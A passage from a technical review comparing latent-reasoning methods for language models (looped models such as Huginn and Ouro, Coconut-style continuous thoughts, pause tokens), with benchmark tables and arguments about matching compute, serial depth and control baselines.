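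At that same budget, however, the unlooped 370M model scored 18.1 and the looped 140M model 16.2. The unlooped model probably does no more arithmetic per token, because the looped model runs a third of its layers ten times. The larger unlooped model is therefore the better choice when there is enough memory for it. This removes most of the apparent conflict with Schwethelm and colleagues, who allow the unlooped model to have more parameters.

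Prairie and colleagues also tested whether a finished model benefits from running more loops than it was trained with. As the number of loops increases, loss falls quickly at first and then levels off near the mean number used in training. A user can therefore save compute by running fewer loops, but can't expect much improvement from running more unless the model is also trained with more.

### Huginn and Ouro

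Huginn and Ouro are much larger looped models, and the published comparisons match them less closely to unlooped models. In the first version of the Huginn paper, Geiping and colleagues describe the model's greatest computation load as equivalent to 50 billion parameters. The equivalence is in arithmetic per token, since running Huginn's 1.5-billion-parameter core 32 times takes about as much work as running an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. An iso-depth baseline would be an ordinary model of roughly that size.

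The comparisons that Arike reviews use much smaller ordinary models instead, including several with 7 billion parameters. Huginn beat two of the older 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on coding and mathematics but scored below the newer OLMo 2. On general knowledge, it only matched the first OLMo. Huginn trained on 800 billion tokens chosen to favour reasoning, which may explain part of this pattern. On grade-school mathematics, it also clearly beat a version of itself without recurrence, but that version did far less computation per token.

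Huginn used more training compute than its token count suggests. Each training token runs forward through every loop, although gradients pass back through only the last eight. We estimate that each token took about 3.6 times as much compute as it would in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, so the same compute could have trained such a model on about 2.9 trillion tokens.

The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the base models were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, first with eight loops and later with four. Schwethelm and colleagues say that Huginn and Ouro often match much larger ordinary models, but that training them takes more compute as the number of loops increases.

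*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that the 2.6B Ouro model, run with four loops, needs 2.63 times as many FLOPs per token as Qwen3-4B and 6.75 times as many as Qwen3-1.7B. On the 2026 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Ouro scored 26.7%, compared with 3.33% for Qwen3-4B and 0% for Qwen3-1.7B. If the test had the usual 30 problems, Ouro solved eight, Qwen3-4B solved one and Qwen3-1.7B solved none.

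This is a large lead for a model with fewer parameters than Qwen3-4B, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping. The models had different pretraining, and Ouro also used a different reinforcement learning method, which rewarded its intermediate loops. An ordinary model would need roughly 10 billion parameters to match Ouro's arithmetic per token.

### Higher loss but better reasoning

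Validation loss averages over all kinds of text, and predicting much of it requires remembered facts. A looped model has fewer parameters for storing facts, so it could have a higher loss and still reason well. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training models with different numbers of layers on 250 billion tokens each. The full-size model had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. In the table, higher scores are better except for perplexity, and the reasoning primitives are short puzzles such as following a chain of variable assignments.

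| Model | Layers stored | Layers applied | Perplexity | Recall of facts | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| Looped twice | 12 | 24 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Looped six times | 4 | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
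| Ordinary, with similar layers | 24 | 24 | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

Looped models beat the baseline with the same number of parameters on every measure. Compared with the 24-layer model, which uses the same amount of computation, they have worse perplexity and recall fewer facts, but do better on the reasoning primitives. On maths word problems, the looped model with 12 layers scores five points higher than the 24-layer model, while the one with four layers scores 4.5 points lower.

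Saunshi and colleagues summarise these results as the percentage of the gap between the two baselines that looping closes. They report 282% for the 12-layer model on maths problems. This figure is large partly because the baselines are only 2.6 points apart.

They also compared looped models with ordinary ones that had the same number of parameters, this time at points in training where both had the same loss. The looped models did better on maths problems and on questions about a supplied text. This supports their claim that looping favours reasoning over memory, but the comparison doesn't match computation, because the looped model uses more computation on each training token and the two may need different numbers of tokens to reach the same loss.

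The last row of the table shows an ordinary 24-layer model that Saunshi and colleagues trained with an added penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The model kept all its parameters and used the same computation per token, yet it equalled or beat both looped models on every measure. The reasoning gains may therefore come from having similar layers rather than from looping itself, which would be needed only to save memory.

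Schwethelm and colleagues couldn't confirm that looping gives an advantage in reasoning. On maths problems and reasoning primitives, the differences between looped and unlooped models were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same model. The exponent fitted to each kind of task was 0.58 for remembered facts and 0.71 for reading comprehension. Looping therefore hurts performance less on reading tasks than on average text, which fits the pattern Saunshi and colleagues found.

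Schwethelm and colleagues' models may have been too weak for this test. We estimate that Saunshi and colleagues used about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train their 24-layer model, 70 times the largest budget in Schwethelm and colleagues' main experiment. But Saunshi and colleagues don't report variation between runs in their table, so it is unclear how much of the uneven pattern on maths problems is due to chance.

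### Tokens multiplied by loops

A looped model that runs all its layers R times per token and writes T tokens of reasoning uses about as much compute on that reasoning as an unlooped model of the same size that writes R × T tokens. A looped model that writes 500 tokens with two loops should therefore be compared with an unlooped model allowed to write 1,000. This estimate leaves out the extra attention compute and cache that the longer text needs.

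Huginn's loops don't seem to replace written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that Huginn did much better on grade-school mathematics with a written chain of thought than with loops alone, even when it was given more loops. Commenting on Arike's post, nostalgebraist noted that Huginn gained more from written reasoning than the ordinary models it was compared with, and that the gain grew with more loops, which would make the two complements. Arike was cautious about this because the larger OLMo models gained nothing from written reasoning, which seemed odd.

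*LoopCoder-v2* compares coding models that each have 7 billion parameters and run one to four loops. All were trained on the same 18 trillion tokens, so the models with more loops used more training compute.

| Loops | SWE-bench Verified | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 34.3% |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The drop after two loops may be specific to this design. To let loops run in parallel, each token receives the previous loop's result from the token before it instead of its own. The paper argues that this mismatch does about the same harm on every loop, while the benefit shrinks after the second. An ordinary sequential loop doesn't have this mismatch.

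The paper then compares the two-loop model with a version fine-tuned to write out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, from 35.4% to 62.3%. Scores on four other benchmarks rose by 2.7 to 6.6 points. The paper concludes that written reasoning and looping together help more than the sum of their separate effects.

Testing this claim requires scores for the looped and unlooped models, each with and without writing. For LiveCodeBench, the paper's table omits only the score for the unlooped model with writing. Without writing, the unlooped model scores 27.4%, and the second loop adds eight points. The combined effect of looping and writing exceeds the sum of their separate effects only if the unlooped model with writing scores below 54.3%. The paper says that writing doesn't improve the unlooped model on these tasks, which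 would put its score far below that level. Even then, an unlooped model allowed to write twice as many tokens would be a fairer baseline for the two-loop model that writes.

### The cost of training each method

Training time also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Training on a written chain takes one pass per example, while training with m continuous thoughts takes m + 1 sequential passes. The next table uses the hypothetical 3-billion-parameter model from the section on arithmetic, with a 100-token question and a ten-token answer.

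| Method | Training FLOPs per example (trillions) | Layers in sequence, forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain-of-thought (24 tokens) | 2.4 | 24 |
| Pause tokens (24) | 2.4 | 24 |
| Continuous thoughts (6) | 2.1 | 168 |
| Looped model (4 loops) | 5.9 | 72 |

The figures assume the software keeps the cache between passes and sends gradients through every step. Under these assumptions, continuous thoughts need the least arithmetic but the longest sequence of operations. They also use the chip inefficiently, because in a batch of 32 examples, a pass that computes one thought per example has only 32 positions to process, while the single pass for the written chains has more than 4,000. This helps explain why Amos and colleagues found that a Coconut training step with ten thoughts took about ten times as long, even though the thoughts add little arithmetic.

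A looped model keeps most of the parallelism because each loop processes all the positions in the text together. It trains much like an ordinary model with more layers. LOTUS, by Fan and colleagues, keeps some of this parallelism because adding latent positions requires more arithmetic but no more passes.

The difference matters most in pretraining. If a model produced a continuous thought before each token of a 2,048-token text, and each thought depended on the last, it would need thousands of successive passes where an ordinary model needs one. Arike describes a trade-off between parallel training and passes that can do more sequential work, and notes that parallel training has mattered more so far. Huginn avoids the problem by learning only loops during pretraining. Afterward, it can feed a final hidden state forward to the next token without special training, but this doesn't appear to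 improve its results.

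## Control models that hold one quantity fixed at a time

A latent model usually differs from its baseline in several ways, such as its training signal, number of positions and serial depth. If it scores higher, any of these could be the reason. Researchers can narrow down the explanation by training a control model with only one of them changed.

The most useful control for continuous thoughts keeps Coconut's curriculum but replaces each thought with a pause token. The number of positions and the FLOPs stay nearly the same, but the pauses add no serial depth.

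If the model with thoughts scores higher, feeding hidden states back probably helped, either by adding depth or by providing richer vectors. The models' training still differs, because Coconut backpropagates through every thought. If the two models score the same, either the task doesn't need the extra depth or the model hasn't learned to use it.

### Coconut's own controls

The main pause-token baseline in the Coconut paper is trained without written reasoning steps, so it isn't a control of this kind. But Hao and colleagues trained other versions of GPT-2 that separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the continuous thoughts.

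| Version | Curriculum | Positions added | Sequential passes added | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | no | 0 | 0 | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Pause tokens | no | 6 | 0 | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Continuous thoughts | no | 6 | 6 | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| No thoughts | yes | 0 | 0 | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Pause tokens | yes | 6 | 0 | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
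| Continuous thoughts (Coconut) | yes | 6 | 6 | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |

On GSM8K, Coconut scores 17.6 points higher than the model that answers directly. The curriculum alone adds 5.1 points, six pause positions add another 2.5, and feeding back hidden states adds the remaining 10.0. These contributions depend on one another, because feeding back hidden states brings no gain without the curriculum.

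On ProsQA, the curriculum accounts for 18.8 of the 20.3 points. Coconut's best-known result is its 19.5-point lead over written reasoning on that dataset, but a model with no thoughts, trained on the same schedule, leads written reasoning by 18 points. The six extra passes therefore add at most 1.5 points, which is close to the variation between runs. Hao and colleagues themselves say that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tasks.

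Even Coconut's ten-point lead over the pause-token model on GSM8K may depend on details of the training schedule. iCoT, a 2024 method that removes the written steps one token at a time until the model answers directly, scores 30.0% on GSM8K with no thoughts or pauses. That is 8.4 points above the version of Coconut without thoughts and only 4.1 below Coconut itself. The Coconut paper takes the iCoT figure from the original iCoT paper, so other training details may differ too. A pause-token model trained on this finer, token-by-token schedule would be a stronger control.

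### A second test with pauses and a changed curriculum

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the pause-token control with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They also trained a mixed-stage version of Coconut, in which each training example has a 0.3 probability of being drawn from a different stage of the curriculum. This changes only the schedule and keeps the thoughts the same. They tested every model with and without its thoughts or pauses.

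| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8K, GPT-2 | After removal | GSM8K, Llama | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.0% | 41.9% | – | 53.3% | – |
| Pause tokens, Coconut's curriculum | 95.4% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 35.7% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 30.8% | 39.1% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

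The comparison between Coconut and the pause-token model agrees with the earlier one. On GSM8K, feedback adds 9.3 points with GPT-2 and 6.4 with Llama. On ProsQA, it adds 2.6 points with GPT-2 and nothing with Llama, where both models score almost 100%. With GPT-2, CODI makes six extra passes on ProsQA but scores 15 points below the pause-token model, which makes none. On that task, the training method matters more than the depth.

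The scores after removal are harder to interpret. Without its thoughts, Coconut with GPT-2 loses 28 points on GSM8K and falls to 7.7%, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a model trained to answer directly. The loss is therefore not a measure of how much the thoughts contribute. The Llama pause-token model loses 23 points without its pauses, although the pauses never gave it any extra sequential passes. A large loss shows that a model has come to depend on its extra positions. We need the separately trained control to measure how much the feedback contributes.

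With GPT-2, the mixed-stage model even improves when its thoughts are removed. It probably writes out its reasoning instead, since some of its training examples contain the full written solution and its scores after removal, 39.1% and 49.4%, are close to those for written reasoning. If so, removing the thoughts increased the number of sequential passes. Counting the written tokens with and without the thoughts would settle this, and would also show whether the model's 51.7% with Llama depends partly on written text.

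The confidence intervals for these scores, about 2.5 points either way on GSM8K, come from resampling the test questions, so they don't cover variation between training runs.

### Whether the thoughts do any work

Matching two models on passes or FLOPs counts all their computation, including any that doesn't affect the answer. Researchers can check for computation that has no effect by altering a trained model's thoughts.

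ProsQA is the clearest case. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reported that Coconut can solve it without reasoning tokens, and Aswal and colleagues found the same. With GPT-2, removing the thoughts or pauses changed the scores of Coconut, CODI and the pause-token model by at most 0.2 points. A baseline matched to Coconut's seven passes on ProsQA would therefore match computation that Coconut doesn't need.

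Aswal and colleagues also transplanted thoughts between questions by copying hidden states from a run on one question into a run on another with a different answer. If the thoughts hold the result of the calculation, the second run should then produce the first question's answer. On ProsQA, copying had almost no effect. On GSM8K with GPT-2, copying all the thoughts together moved Coconut and CODI most of the way to the first question's answer. With Llama, it still worked for CODI but had almost no effect on Coconut, so the same method can depend on its thoughts in one base model and hardly at all in another.

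A model can also respond to thoughts it doesn't need. On ProsQA, strongly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's thoughts changed its answers more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues suggest that the model has another way to reach the answer, which it uses when the thoughts are missing.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* describes a related test on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model received the reasoning it had produced for a different question, either as written text or as five continuous thoughts. The swapped thoughts occupy the same positions, but they can't contain any calculation about the current question.

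| Model | Written reasoning, before and after | Answers changed | Coconut, before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

Swapping the thoughts changed between 8% and 23% of Coconut's answers but hardly affected its accuracy. The thoughts therefore influenced some answers but did almost nothing to help these models answer correctly.

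The result may not extend to tasks where thoughts are useful. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ProntoQA but did the swaps on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that often test knowledge, and the thoughts may not have helped on those questions anyway. The large drop in accuracy for written reasoning is also ambiguous. Text from another question can name the wrong option and mislead the model, which would lower accuracy even if the model could have answered without any reasoning.

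Another experiment in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* lacks a necessary control. The researchers trained Coconut on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, adding passages that hinted at the right answer, then tested it with passages that hinted at wrong ones. After the first epoch, when the model still wrote out its reasoning, about 20% of its errors followed the false hint. From the second epoch, when latent thoughts began to replace the text, nearly all did. They conclude that latent tokens encourage shortcuts, but by then the model had also trained on the hints for longer. Training a model for as many epochs with written reasoning throughout would show which change was responsible.

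Patterns inside the thoughts are weaker evidence than any of these interventions. Hao and colleagues made Coconut continue in text after each thought on ProsQA and measured the probability of each category it could name next. The probabilities resembled a breadth-first search, spreading over several branches and gradually settling on the branches that led to the answer. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause-token model, so it isn't evidence that Coconut's extra passes carried out a search. They also cite *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) among the work that attributes such patterns to shortcuts.

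### Five versions of one small model

If pauses and thoughts score the same on ProsQA, the problems may be too easy to reveal a difference between the two methods. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, tested this with longer problems. Each problem lists relations such as "A is B" and asks which of two candidates a starting category leads to. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems of three to six steps, then tested them on problems of seven to twelve steps.

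| Version | Positions added | Sequential passes added | Accuracy on longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0 | 0 | clearly below the latent models |
| Pause tokens | 6 | 0 | clearly below the latent models |
| Written proof | 21 or more | 21 or more | lowest |
| Continuous thoughts | 6 | 6 | second highest |
| Continuous thoughts, bottleneck | 6 | 6 | highest |

In the bottleneck version, the model can't access the question when it answers, so any information from the question must pass through the six thoughts. All five versions had the same layers, problems, batch size and optimizer settings, but only the written-proof version was trained on intermediate steps.

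On problems of the trained length, the pause-token model came close to the near-perfect latent models. On longer problems the latent models did clearly better, which is evidence that feedback helps. A test at only the original length would have missed this benefit. The latent models also learned without a curriculum, whereas Coconut scored only 76.1% on ProsQA without one. This may be because Cheng and Zhang used a larger training set, or because they started from random weights instead of GPT-2.

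However, the longer problems also lack a cue found in the training problems, where fewer relations tend to lead to the correct candidate than to the wrong one. The procedure that generates the longer problems gives each candidate exactly one incoming relation. When Cheng and Zhang edited problems to reverse the cue, the accuracy of the answer-only and pause-token models changed sharply, while the latent models were much less affected. The pause-token model may therefore have failed on the longer problems because the cue was missing rather than because it lacked enough depth. Testing it on longer problems that keep the cue would help separate the two explanations.

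### Different mechanisms at unequal compute

To study how the models find their answers, Cheng and Zhang also built pairs of problems whose answers differ because of one exchange of relations at a chosen distance from the start. They copied a single thought from one problem into the other. In the bottleneck model, copying an early thought could change the answer if the exchange was near the start, but if it was farther away, only copying a later thought could. For an exchange four steps from the start, copying a thought raised the share of changed answers by up to 70 percentage points. This is good evidence that successive passes did successive parts of the search. The pattern was less clear in the other latent model and absent with pause tokens.

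They conclude that different forms of thinking lead to different mechanisms, and say that the five versions differ only in that form. But the form also determines the serial depth. The pause-token model has four layers between question and answer and the latent models have 28, so the pause-token model couldn't have spread a search over seven passes. Its different mechanism may reflect only what four layers can do. A 28-layer model with pauses, or a looped model that applies its four layers seven times, would test this. If either learned the same search as the latent models, depth could explain the difference without any special property of continuous thoughts.

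In one of the analyses, the written-proof model's proofs were at least 21 tokens long, which gives it 88 or more layers of depth, three times as many as the latent models. Yet it often chose its first step based on how many relations led into and out of each category, and it did worst on the longer problems. Too little depth can't explain these results, but its training might. It learned to copy the shortest proof one statement at a time, so it had to commit to a branch immediately.

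We can attribute a difference in mechanism to the form of reasoning only if both models had enough computation for either mechanism. If the model with less computation uses a simpler mechanism, its smaller budget may explain the difference.

### Two models against one

Some latent methods use a second network for the reasoning. In a 2024 design by Luyang Liu and colleagues, the base model processes the question, and a coprocessor takes the base model's cache and produces several latent vectors in parallel. The base model then uses these vectors as extra input when it answers. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues asked whether the second network is necessary in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025). Their control is a single model with the same number of learned input vectors, which work like pause tokens except that each has its own embedding.

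They trained both systems on Coconut's curriculum with 12 latent positions.

| System | GSM8K, GPT-2 | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Qwen3 | ProsQA, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, base model frozen | 16.5% | 52.6% | 22.4% | 81.0% |
| Two models, trained together | 31.5% | 99.0% | 38.6% | 99.5% |
| One model with learned inputs | 26.5% | 97.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |

With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, the second model brings no measurable benefit. With GPT-2 it adds five points on GSM8K, but the two systems being compared match only in their number of latent positions. The two-model system has about twice as many parameters and makes three passes where the single model makes one. Its latent positions also go through a network twice, for 24 position-passes instead of 12. Any of these differences could account for the five points. Coda-Forno and colleagues also report that a single model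 with as many parameters as the pair performs better.

Controlling for training data changed an earlier result. Liu and colleagues had compared their two-model system with the original base model, which had been trained on less text. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained the base model alone on as much text as the two-model system. With GPT-2, this control averaged 2.7 points more than Liu's design on five general benchmarks. With Qwen3, Liu's design kept a lead of 2.1 points, but the further training alone had made Qwen3 worse at these benchmarks, so part of that lead may reflect the control's decline.

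Their comparison with Coconut also depends on how they count computation. They estimate that the two-model system needs (N + 1)/3 times fewer passes and FLOPs than Coconut for N latent vectors, because Coconut makes N + 1 passes and the two-model system always makes three. This ratio is right for sequential passes, but it holds for FLOPs only if Coconut reprocesses the whole sequence for every thought. With a KV cache, Coconut needs 12 position-passes for 12 thoughts, half as many as the two-model system needs for its latent vectors.

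In some experiments, Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the computation fixed and changed only the training. The two-model GPT-2 system scored 31.5% on GSM8K with the curriculum and 11.2% without it. On Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy with 16 latent vectors was 51.1%. The vectors overlapped heavily, and adding a training penalty to push them apart raised accuracy to 62.6%. Both runs used the same positions and passes, so the first model must have left some of its computation unused. The penalty brought no clear gain on GSM8K, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

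### Loops against a written chain

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, compared a looped model directly with written reasoning. He modified the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B so that its middle 12 layers could run repeatedly. The task was to follow a table of rules, such as "Ben passes to Max", for a given number of steps. Training on intermediate answers taught the model to perform one step per loop.

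Shapiro trained the models on problems of up to eight steps and tested them on 128 problems at each length from one to 14.

| Model | All lengths | 1 to 10 steps | 11 to 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 0.5B | 84.0% | 96.4% | 53.1% |
| Written steps, 0.5B | 72.1% | 99.9% | 2.5% |
| Answer only, 0.5B | 27.7% | 34.1% | 11.7% |
| Answer only, 1.5B | 36.6% | 46.7% | 11.3% |

The larger answer-only model controls for parameter count. Tripling the parameters adds nine points overall, far less than either way of adding sequential steps, so sequential steps are evidently much more useful than a bigger model for this task.

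The comparison between the looped model and the written-chain model is less clear. The written-chain model is slightly better up to ten steps, but it drops from 127 correct answers out of 128 at ten steps to 13 at 11 and none beyond that. Shapiro suggests that a small model may lose coherence over a long text. But the written-chain model always generated 96 tokens, the fixed limit. If each step takes about nine tokens, ten steps fit and 11 don't, so the limit alone could explain the drop. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether the looped model has any lead in accuracy.

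At 14 steps, the looped model takes 302 milliseconds and the written chain takes 2,284. The difference comes from serial depth: the looped model applies 180 layers in sequence, while 96 written tokens require about 2,300. But the looped model does more arithmetic. Fourteen loops over half the layers take as much arithmetic as 7.5 ordinary passes, so a 100-token question needs about 750 position-passes, compared with about 196 for the written chain. By our estimate, the looped model is 7.6 times as fast with nearly four times the arithmetic. The timing applies to one question at a time, and it favours the looped model on short problems because the written-chain model keeps generating after it has answered.

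Shapiro states that the models weren't matched on training history or FLOPs. The looped model trained for 10,500 steps and the written-chain model for at most 4,000, although the written-chain model gained only one more correct answer in its last 2,000 steps. The looped model also received the right number of loops for every problem. A related version that Shapiro trained to choose the number itself was right on only 70 of 768 problems.

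The loops computed useful intermediate results, though. After a last stage of training that rewarded only the final answer, the model still held the correct intermediate result after 625 of the 640 loops that Shapiro checked. When he ran extra loops, the model usually continued to the next person in the chain.

### Serial computation as a complete explanation

One possible explanation for these results is that reasoning helps only because it gives a model more sequential operations. If so, written tokens, thoughts and loops would be interchangeable at equal depth. The ten-point gap between thoughts and pauses on GSM8K fits this explanation, as does the small benefit of extra parameters in Shapiro's test.

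Models with equal depth often score very differently. Coconut makes seven passes with or without its curriculum, but scores about 20 points lower on GSM8K without the curriculum. Models with very different depths can also score about the same. In Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, CODI with six thoughts got 41.8% on GSM8K and written reasoning got 41.9%, although a written chain on this dataset usually takes more than 20 tokens.

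A defender of the hypothesis could reply that only the depth a model uses should count. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because any exception could be explained by unused depth. Researchers can test it if they can measure the useful steps independently of the score, as Shapiro did by reading the intermediate result after each loop.

A more basic objection is that the serial computation a written chain provides depends on its content. Only the choice of token carries a result from the model's last layer back to its first. If that token is always a full stop, the chain is no deeper than a row of pause tokens. Hao and colleagues cite *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), which found that such filler works well for highly parallel problems but doesn't extend what a model can express the way written reasoning does.

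Feeding back hidden states adds depth and also passes richer vectors between steps. A control could separate these two effects by replacing each continuous thought with the nearest word embedding before the next pass. The model would keep Coconut's positions, passes and curriculum, but each step would carry only as much information as a token. If it matched Coconut on GSM8K, depth would account for the ten-point gap. If it fell to the level of the pause-token model, the richer vectors would be the likelier explanation. Rounding to a word blocks the gradients between thoughts, so a fair test would need a training method that works around this.
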